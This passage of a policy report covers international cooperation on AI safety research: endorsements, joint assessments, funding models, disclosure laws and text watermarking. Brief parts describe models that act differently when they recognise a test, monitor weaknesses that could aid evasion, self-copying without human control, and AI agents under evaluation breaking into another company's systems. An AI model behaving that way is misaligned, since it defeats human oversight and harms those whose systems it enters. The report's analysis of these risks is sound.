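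If the same developers worked together on a new training method that made models give fewer false answers and also solve harder problems, the second effect would be a capability externality. Success would advance the frontier, and the partner with the weaker model might gain more. To test the method on their best models, the developers might have to share code, training data or access to the models, which would expose trade secrets and create opportunities for sabotage.

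They could reduce the last two risks by working only on small, public models. But if a method developed on those models also worked on large ones, both countries could still use it to build more powerful systems. The concern is strongest for new methods. RLHF is already public and widely used, so another joint paper on it would reveal much less than the original discovery did.

### What scientists on both sides have endorsed

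*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is an agreed list of research priorities, written for scientists, companies and governments. It came out of a meeting in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A second meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, produced a new edition.

The 2026 contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Others work for public bodies in Singapore, Britain, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. Two come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. No contributor lists a US government body as an employer.

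These contributors have shown that they are willing to talk, but their participation doesn't commit their employers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's copy of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, includes a note that contributors take part as individuals.

They want evaluations that remain reliable when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, harder tests of hacking ability, and secure arrangements for outside testers. They also want methods that remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, and that stop users from training it back in. In 2026 they made society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse a separate priority, because that year's incidents had shown that prevention often fails.

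Bengio and colleagues describe some of this work as an "area of mutual interest", where rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage. They take the idea from Bucknall and colleagues but apply it more widely, including to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to share because the tests may involve national secrets.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller meetings of senior scientists and governance experts, who ask for more. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang is a Tsinghua professor and a former president of Baidu, the Chinese technology company.

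The organisers' summaries in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* cover the first four meetings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

| Meeting | Some of the signatories | Main requests |
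|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, the head of Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance | Bans on particular dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human control |
| Venice, September 2024 | Former Irish president Mary Robinson, Sam Bowman of Anthropic | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, and more research on safety and verification |
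| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, Bowman, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun | Required safety tests, limits that outsiders can check, and research on systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Joint prevention of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The London signatories warned that within a year, people with little technical skill could gain some of a state's hacking abilities. They asked governments to recognise this as a common threat, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and get better at evaluating them. These requests are narrower than the Beijing bans.

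The endorsements are not independent of one another or of the risk analysis. All four founders of the dialogues sit on the Singapore Consensus steering committee. Bengio also co-wrote Bucknall and colleagues' paper with Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus. The statements show that an influential group in both countries has held the same position for three years. They provide much less evidence about researchers who didn't attend, or about governments.

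### How much rivals already work together

The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than researchers from any other pair of countries. The figure comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) and covers all AI research, including work that makes models more powerful.

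Safety is a small part of that research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI papers. About 30 per cent had American authors and 12 per cent had Chinese authors. These figures are estimates, because ETO defined safety broadly, used a machine-learning model to find the articles, and left out papers published only in Chinese.

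Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers, and kept that position. However, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. Their figures stop at 2022 because later data were incomplete, so they can't show whether recent tensions have reduced joint work.

The pattern also depends on what counts as safety. *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers research on bias in AI, where Americans wrote 29 papers with British colleagues, 17 with Canadians, 14 with Germans and only 13 with Chinese researchers. Researchers in developing countries were largely missing from these collaborations. An agenda set by American and Chinese scientists would therefore not necessarily reflect the needs of the countries whose support a global agreement requires.

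China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize-winning 2026 student essay, argues that joint research on AI governance grew while cooperation on policy broke down. But CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that Chinese scientific organisations shunned the 2026 NeurIPS conference, a major AI meeting, after it refused papers from certain Chinese scholars because of American sanctions. The law may therefore prevent academics from working together even when they are willing.

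### Would sharing help a rival catch up?

Some Americans want cooperation on safety only if the United States keeps its lead. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development together with limits on China's access to advanced chips and action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues report in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* that this disappointed Chinese safety experts. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told them that the experts wanted to work with the United States, but that the essay made the room for cooperation look narrower than they had expected.

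The worry about rivals catching up is reasonable even for research that doesn't raise test scores. Bengio and colleagues note that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents, and that solving these problems would help innovation. A country that learns to make its agents reliable could therefore sell more of them and use them in its own economy sooner. This is in tension with the same document's claim that sharing safety research creates little or no competitive disadvantage.

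Supporters of sharing reply that some knowledge protects everyone. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental explosion could have started a war that neither side wanted, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Boeing and Airbus likewise share safety information although they are competitors.

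The same reasoning applies to AI when the danger comes from a third party. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so strong safeguards on American models offer limited protection if a foreign open-weight model will soon be able to give the same help. The United States and China would then each benefit from better safeguards on the other's models.

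Joint research should also focus on dangers that worry all the countries involved. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social disruption than about AI threatening humanity's existence. He sees some shared concern about cyberattacks and systems that escape control. Joint research on those two dangers is more likely to succeed than a project to decide which values a chatbot should express.

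The case for sharing protocols, incident definitions and reviews of published research is stronger than the case against it, because a rival learns little that would improve its models and everyone can compare results more easily. The same is true of verification tools that anyone can inspect, but much less so of tools that depend on secret chip designs.

Partners could also share most safeguards for open-weight models. Filtering weapons-related material out of training data, for example, makes a model less dangerous without making it more capable in other ways. Partners could share the filtering method but would need to protect the list of removed documents, because the list could help someone find that material.

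It is less clear that rivals can safely share research on monitoring. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly test control and monitoring systems without the risks of testing the models themselves. But a detailed account of how a monitor fails would also help anyone trying to evade it, so partners should fix serious weaknesses before describing them.

Rival countries can share some safety evaluations more easily than others. Governments have little reason to hide tests for false answers or for performance in different languages. They have much more reason to hide tests of hacking and weapons knowledge, because the questions and the best methods for drawing out a model's abilities could help an attacker or a rival developer. They could still agree on how to report results and on what level of risk is too high.

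Bucknall and colleagues do not analyze interpretability as a separate area. Interpretability work on public models seems fairly safe to share, but a method that explains why a model fails may also show a developer how to improve it.

The objection is strongest for new alignment methods that also make models more capable or easier to sell. An exception would be a method that reliably kept AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval. A rival's failure to use such a method could endanger every country, so the leading country might be better off sharing it, even if doing so narrowed its lead.

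## Funding and organising joint safety research

Once rival governments agree that a topic is safe to share, they still have to decide who pays, who does the work and who sees the results. The four main arrangements require very different contributions.

| Arrangement | What each country puts in | What it gets out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint assessment of evidence | Experts' time and a share of a small secretariat | A common account of what researchers know | International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel |
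| Parallel national programmes | Its own institute, staff and budget | Comparable methods and some of the other members' findings | The network of AI safety institutes |
| Pooled grant fund | Money or computing power | Research by the strongest applicants, wherever they work | The Alignment Project |
| Common laboratory | Large payments over many years, staff and perhaps access to models | Shared facilities and a vote on how to use them | None for AI, CERN in physics |

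A government can help to assess published evidence while giving away almost nothing, but if it joins a joint laboratory, it may have to open its companies' best models to foreign scientists.

### The International AI Safety Report

The interim scientific report of May 2024 grew into a series called the International AI Safety Report. The second full edition, published in February 2026, reviews existing research on general-purpose AI and contains no new experiments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat.

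Governments can comment on the report but can't veto it. Under the rules for the first edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel can't agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

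Those rules were due for review before later editions, but the 2026 edition kept their main features. The chair had ultimate responsibility, the writers had full discretion over the content, and the advisory panel gave only technical feedback.

China is among the countries and organisations that nominated advisers for the 2026 report, but the United States is not. The United States backed the 2025 edition and commented on drafts of the new one, then declined to support it for reasons that remain unclear. The industry reviewers still included the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese developers.

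### The UN scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does similar work under a mandate from all member states. General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025), which sets out the panel's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

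More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40. Two are American and two are Chinese. The panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

The panel makes no policy recommendations because the resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This restriction helps because a government that opposes mandatory testing can accept a finding that current tests are unreliable, provided it doesn't come with a demand for new law. Excluding military AI removes another reason for governments to object.

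Evidence and advice are hard to separate in practice. The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that closing such gaps would take sustained investment. That is close to a recommendation, although it doesn't tell any government which policy to adopt.

The panel finished the report within four months of its first meeting, after three days in person and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Members affirmed their broad agreement with the report but did not have to endorse every point. Requiring consensus makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it can also exclude warnings based on new or disputed evidence.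 Because the field changes so fast, those may be the warnings governments most need to hear.

### The vote and the critics

The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025. When it appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions. The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

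Governments that had let the resolution pass six months earlier now disagreed about the panel. The American delegate called it and the Global Dialogue a ["significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence"](#). Ukraine, which abstained, supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

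Other critics think the panel is a good idea but hasn't shown that it is independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without stating how much each gave or on what conditions. The panel's report also omits the members' declarations of interests. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't require the disclosures to be public.

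Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel's science. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but they find mostly consensus in its report. The panel warns that developers often assess their own systems, yet it relies on developers' evidence for many of its claims about what AI can do. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the interests of prominent members, though they don't question those members' integrity and say they have no evidence that donors control the panel.

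The critics disclose connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the magazine that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Their request for itemised declarations is still reasonable, since the European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

They are less persuasive on interference by states. Governments approve the best-known summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, and Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI panel faces anything comparable. The panel's *FAQ* says its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. That independence also leaves the panel without settled procedures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that a plenary of member states sets the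 IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest and report preparation, whereas the AI panel has to write its own.

Bengio leads both assessments, and two of the panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. So agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be. But the 2026 safety report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier, partly to avoid repeating the panel's broader work.

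The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish short briefs between its annual reports, which lets joint assessment respond faster to events. It released the first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In it, the panel concludes that stopping those agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones. Every government received the same account of an event inside one American company, which may be the most useful thing joint assessment offers a country with no AI safety institute.

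### Parallel national programmes

Governments that want new research as well as reviews can each fund their own research and agree on priorities. Ten members do this through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, set up in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their founding mission statement, the members planned to advance research on the risks of advanced AI and to share the most relevant results "as appropriate", so each institute decides what to hold back.

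In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes a narrower job, which may be easier for a government wary of safety regulation to support.

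The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping results comparable. Members also divided up some open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than just the models inside them, Canada's about what evaluators should publish, and France's about what to test first when time and computing power are short.

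This division of labour costs little, but the members have very unequal funding. The British institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Singapore's receives about S$10 million a year. The American centre has worked with roughly US$10 million a year, although most of the leading developers are American. The network has no large common budget to offset these differences. When it launched in November 2024, governments and other funders announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but as separate national commitments.

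China is not a member of the network. In February 2025 it set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing universities and research institutes and represents them abroad. China has supported both joint assessments but stayed outside the network, while the United States belongs to the network but has not supported both assessments. No current arrangement for AI safety research has the full backing of both governments.

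China could still take part in some of the network's work if the members opened their guidance to everyone and kept the sensitive tests, such as those for hacking and weapons knowledge, in smaller groups.

### A pooled grant fund

In parallel programmes, each country tends to fund its own researchers, even when the best idea comes from another country. A pooled fund avoids this by collecting contributions and then choosing among applicants from many countries.

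The nearest example is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Its partners include Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026 Britain announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and that total funding had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers also receive computing time.

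These are modest sums. If the entire £27 million went to the first 60 projects, each would receive £450,000 on average, and the true average must be lower because Britain planned a second round for the summer. Grants of this size can pay for a small university team but not for training a large model.

The project gives grants internationally, but one government's institute runs it, and some of the money comes from companies whose products the research is meant to make safer. A fund meant to win the trust of rival governments would need rules that stop donors from choosing the projects, even though company money doesn't make the results wrong. Tucker and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for the UN panel, which would be funded by pooled contributions instead of national donations that donors could tie to particular work.

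A larger fund would also raise a long-standing dispute about fairness. Suppose three countries contribute equally, and reviewers pick the best proposals regardless of nationality. If one country's universities win two-thirds of the money, the other two countries may ask why they are subsidising a competitor. The European Space Agency deals with this by placing contracts in each member state roughly in proportion to what that state pays. Governments like the guarantee, but it can send money to weaker proposals.

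The case for such a guarantee is weaker for safety research because the results are usually published, so even countries that haven't paid can use them. A fund that reserved some grants for researchers in developing countries would give those governments a reason to support it and bring in languages and uses of AI that the main laboratories rarely study. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a much bigger global fund of $3 billion, but for capacity-building rather than safety research.

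### A common laboratory

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, proposes that governments go further and jointly build an "AI Safety Project" modelled on large scientific collaborations. The project would give leading scientists substantial computing power, a strong engineering staff and access to frontier models under agreements with developers. Members would share the cost, and the safety methods it developed would be available to all.

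Ho and colleagues saw two main difficulties. If the laboratory hired the best safety researchers away from AI companies, the companies' own models could become less safe. The companies might also refuse the laboratory access to their models because of the risk to their security and trade secrets.

People use the looser label "CERN for AI" for projects with quite different aims. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a plan for a laboratory that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and make Europe more competitive, at an estimated cost of €30 to €35 billion over the first three years. The European Commission has also invoked CERN for its RAISE programme, which began with a €107 million pilot in late 2025, but RAISE mainly helps European scientists use AI in their work. Neither is a plan for rivals to study safety together, and an institution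 that builds powerful models to catch up with America and China would become another competitor.

Twelve countries founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. It now has 25 member states, and each pays according to its national income. Its convention forbids work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. The funding formula works partly because no member is far ahead of the others. If the United States, China and the EU were the only members of an AI laboratory funded the same way, the United States would pay about two-fifths of the cost, based on rough 2025 figures for the size of each economy. That would be the largest share, yet the United States might learn the least because its companies are the most advanced.

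Open publication would be even harder. A measurement of the Higgs boson gives nobody a commercial or military lead, so CERN can publish it. A joint AI laboratory might discover how to remove a model's safeguards, or find a training method that makes models both safer and more capable. It would have to decide which results to publish, which to share only with members and which to restrict to a few people, and members would have to trust whoever made those decisions.

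The physical facilities differ too. Physicists need CERN because no European country wanted to build such large accelerators alone, whereas AI companies already own the equivalent facilities. Accelerators also last for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years. A joint laboratory without access to frontier models could still study open-weight ones, but many universities can already do that for much less money.

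ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, is in some ways a closer model because its members include both the United States and China, along with the EU, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The EU pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. Members contribute mostly components, so each government can spend its share at home, and all of them may use the resulting technology. The arrangement has lasted two decades despite political rivalry between members. But ITER's builders first hoped to switch the reactor on in 2016 and now expect to begin research in 2034. An AI safety laboratory delayed that long would be useless for any model that exists today.

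A joint laboratory would have to overcome secrecy, cost and delay, and for work on public models it has no clear advantage over a well-funded grant programme. The case for one is strongest where researchers need expensive computing and would not trust results from any single country, as with tools for checking compliance with an agreement.

### Public money beside industry money

A fairer way to compare safety funding with AI spending is to set annual running costs at public institutes against a company's annual research and development spending. Comparisons often set research grants against the cost of building data centres instead, which exaggerates the gap because data centres last for years and mostly serve paying customers.

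At 2025 exchange rates, the British, Canadian, American and Singaporean budgets above total roughly $110 million a year. According to press reports of its accounts, OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or $13.4 billion a year at that rate. This is about 120 times the combined budgets of the four government institutes.

Both numbers are uncertain. The company's figure comes from leaked accounts and is more than a year old. The public figure mixes annual budgets with an average over five years, covers testing as well as research, and omits university grants, the other members of the network and China. If the omitted money doubled the public total, the ratio would still be about 60.

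The comparison also doesn't measure how much companies spend on safety, because OpenAI's figure covers all its research and developers don't report safety spending consistently. If 1 per cent of that research budget went to safety, that would be $134 million, more than the four institutes have between them. Governments that want safety research they can all trust would have to spend considerably more, or persuade companies to open some of their work to outsiders.

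## Telling people when they meet an AI or its output

The EU, China, South Korea, India and California have all written AI disclosure rules that have a good deal in common, even though such rules, unlike government funding for joint research, change the products companies sell.

The rules cover both interaction disclosure and content marking. Interaction disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. A bank that uses an AI voice to answer its phones might have it identify itself as an AI before asking for an account number. Content marking means labelling AI-generated text, images, sound or video, visibly or in machine-readable form. If the bank also publishes an AI-generated picture of customers, it could print "AI" in the corner and embed a hidden signal in the file.

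A country can easily require that people be told when they are talking to an AI without requiring that AI content be marked, or vice versa. Someone who knowingly chats with an AI can paste its answer into a letter, and the recipient won't know where it came from. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) divides content marking into an embedded signal, which lets software detect AI content, and a visible notice, which informs a person.

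### What the laws require

The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current text of the EU's main transparency rules. The rules set separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. They must also mark their systems' output in machine-readable form. Deployers must visibly label some AI-written text about public affairs, as well as deepfakes, which are AI-made images, sound or video that people could mistake for real.

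According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's guidelines don't require disclosure for an automatic out-of-office email, because it involves neither AI nor a real exchange. An AI agent that contacts a person must disclose that it is artificial and say who it is acting for.

The EU's code of practice explains how companies can meet the duties on marking and labelling. Signing it is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. Companies that don't sign must prove their compliance by other means and may face more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

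The EU delayed only one of these duties. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems on the market before 2 August. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the delay did not cover chatbots or deepfake labels. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that the delay has now expired.

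China's labelling rules, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), involve more parties. Services that generate content must add hidden labels to their files, and often visible ones too. Social media platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn viewers when they find one. If there is no hidden label but the user says the content is AI-generated, the platform warns that it may be. If the platform itself finds signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

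A second set of Chinese rules, on AI companions, took effect in July 2026. According to Just Security, they apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Providers must make clear that the companion is an AI. The December 2025 draft also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

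| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Main exceptions | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | A person deals directly with an AI system | Provider | Obvious cases, authorised criminal investigations | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | AI generates or alters text, images, sound or video | Provider | Standard editing, source code, authorised criminal investigations | As above | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
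| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deepfakes, and published AI text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Personal use, text under human editorial control, lighter notice for art and satire | As above | 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Content under Article 50(2) and (4) | Companies that sign | No watermark on text under 200 tokens | None of its own | Published 10 June 2026 |
| China, labelling measures | AI-generated text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | Generation services, platforms, app stores and users | Services may omit the visible label at a user's request if they keep logs for six months | Set by existing laws | 1 September 2025 |
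| China, human-like AI services | AI that imitates a person and sustains emotional interaction with the public | Provider | Ordinary customer service, question-and-answer tools | Existing laws, and under the draft also suspension of the service | 15 July 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Products using generative or high-impact AI, and realistic synthetic media | Companies that develop or offer AI | Obvious cases, internal use, lighter notice for art | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year | 22 January 2026 |
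| India, synthetic media rules | Realistic AI-made or altered images, sound or video | Services that let users create it, large social media platforms | Routine editing, text on its own, good-faith documents and teaching material | Loss of legal protection for what users post | 20 February 2026 |
| California, chatbot laws | Bots that pose as human to sell something or sway a vote, and companion chatbots that people could take for human | Whoever uses the bot, and the companion's operator | Customer service bots and many game characters, under the companion law | At least $1,000 per violation in private lawsuits over companions | 1 July 2019 for bots, 1 January 2026 for companions |
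| California, AI Transparency Act | AI-generated images, sound and video | Providers with over a million monthly users | Text, and films or games without users' own content | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | 2 August 2026, with duties for large platforms in 2027 and camera makers in 2028 |

These governments agree that realistic AI-generated images, sound and video should carry a mark, and that the company offering the generator should do most of the marking. All of them except India also require some form of disclosure when a person is interacting with an AI.

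The EU, China and South Korea include text in their rules on AI-generated content, while India and California leave it out. The EU exempts someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it online, but China requires users to declare AI content when they publish it. The EU's maximum fine is several hundred times South Korea's, so companies can face very different pressure to comply with similarly worded rules.

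Governments could agree that an AI companion must identify itself as an AI and still disagree about how it should behave afterwards. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University (2026) compared China's draft rules for AI companions with laws in New York and California. She argues that the American laws let users decide what relationship they want with a machine and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas China assumes that users are vulnerable and expects designers to build in particular social values.

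### Labels and state control of content

China requires the hidden label in an AI-generated file to include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content, as well as the fact that the file came from an AI. A platform that handles the file adds its own name or code and another reference number. Companies also submit labelling material when they register their algorithms or undergo safety assessments.

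App stores in China must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling documents. *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled*, an article in the state-run Global Times, describes proper labelling as a condition for an app's approval. An app that ignores the rule may therefore never reach users.

The same system could help officials find the person behind a post. China requires many online services to verify users' identities, so officials could use a reference number and the provider's records to trace a satirical image to an account and then to a name. The labelling measures don't list this as a purpose, but they don't rule it out.

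Labeling mistakes could also benefit a government. A platform may attach a "suspected" label to genuine footage of a protest or an accident, and viewers could then dismiss the footage. This might happen in any country where platforms use software to guess a file's origin, but it is more dangerous where the authorities control the platform and people can't safely challenge the label.

Labelling rules can also come with restrictions on speech. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures* records that the Chinese rules on human-like services ban some content outright. The amendment that introduced India's labelling duty also cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to 3, which leaves them little time to question the order.

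Western rules call for some of the same information. California's law requires a hidden mark with the provider's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier, but it also bars the provider's public detection tool from revealing personal information. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, under the EU code signatories should keep privacy-sensitive details out of optional metadata unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them.

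Democracies would more easily accept an international text if it called for a mark that identifies content as AI-generated, and perhaps names the tool, but contains no information about the user. China could add its own requirements at home without asking other countries to adopt them.

### How marking works

Visible labels are the simplest kind. China's mandatory technical standard allows the text "AI", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025), and the EU offers an optional icon with the same two letters. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Zhipu AI's Qingyan chatbot displays an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy. Such labels are easy to understand but also easy to crop out or delete.

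Signed metadata is a record attached to the image file. The provider's software computes a short code, called a hash, that depends on every part of the image. It then signs the hash and the record with a secret key. Another program can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether anyone has changed the image since.

The best-known standard for signed metadata is C2PA, which technology and media companies developed together. The EU code calls for digitally signed and time-stamped metadata without naming a product, but IPTC believes that only C2PA currently fits the description. China's labelling measures require metadata and forbid forging labels, but they don't require a signature, which would make forgery detectable.

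A watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, makes tiny changes to an image's pixels or a recording's frequencies. People can't see or hear these changes, but software can often find the pattern even after someone has cropped or compressed the file, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

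A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues published a widely cited method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, a program uses the preceding token and a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change at every step, so no particular words stand out to a reader.

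The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, γ (gamma) is the share that would be green by chance, and *g* is the number of green tokens found. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies in text without a watermark.

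Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each step. Text without a watermark would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 texts without a watermark would score that high. If someone edits the text and the count drops to 115, z falls to about 2.1, which about one in 60 texts without a watermark would reach by chance.

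Watermarks are much harder to detect in short texts. In the unedited example, 65 per cent of the tokens are green. The same share in a text of 50 tokens gives a z of about 2.1, no higher than that of the edited version of the longer text. This helps explain why the EU code requires no watermark on text under 200 tokens.

The method also requires that the model have a choice of words. If "Paris" is on the red list, a model that has to name the capital of France must still use it. Computer code often leaves as little choice, and the Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking.

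Experts rejected the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Some users worry that they do, and the question became practical in August 2026, when Anthropic explained how it would mark text from Claude, its AI model.

In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of about 20 million chatbot responses with and without a watermark and found no meaningful difference. The researchers were testing their own company's watermark, and a thumbs-up is a crude measure of writing quality. Still, the test was large enough to detect any drop in quality that many users cared about.

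### False alarms and lost marks

Even a tiny error rate can produce many false accusations if people use the detector often enough. Suppose universities check 100,000 essays, of which 5,000 came from a chatbot that adds a watermark. If they flagged only essays with a z-score of 4 or more, they would wrongly flag about 3 of the 95,000 that students wrote themselves, but would also miss many AI essays that students had edited.

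If the universities lowered the threshold to 2 to catch the edited essays, the detector would also flag about 2.3 per cent of the honest ones, or roughly 2,160. Even if it caught 4,500 of the AI essays, almost a third of the accused students would be innocent.

False alarms increase with the number of providers, because each may use its own secret key and a careful checker has to test for every key. With 100 keys and a threshold of 4, the expected number of innocent students flagged rises from 3 to about 300. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more edited text.

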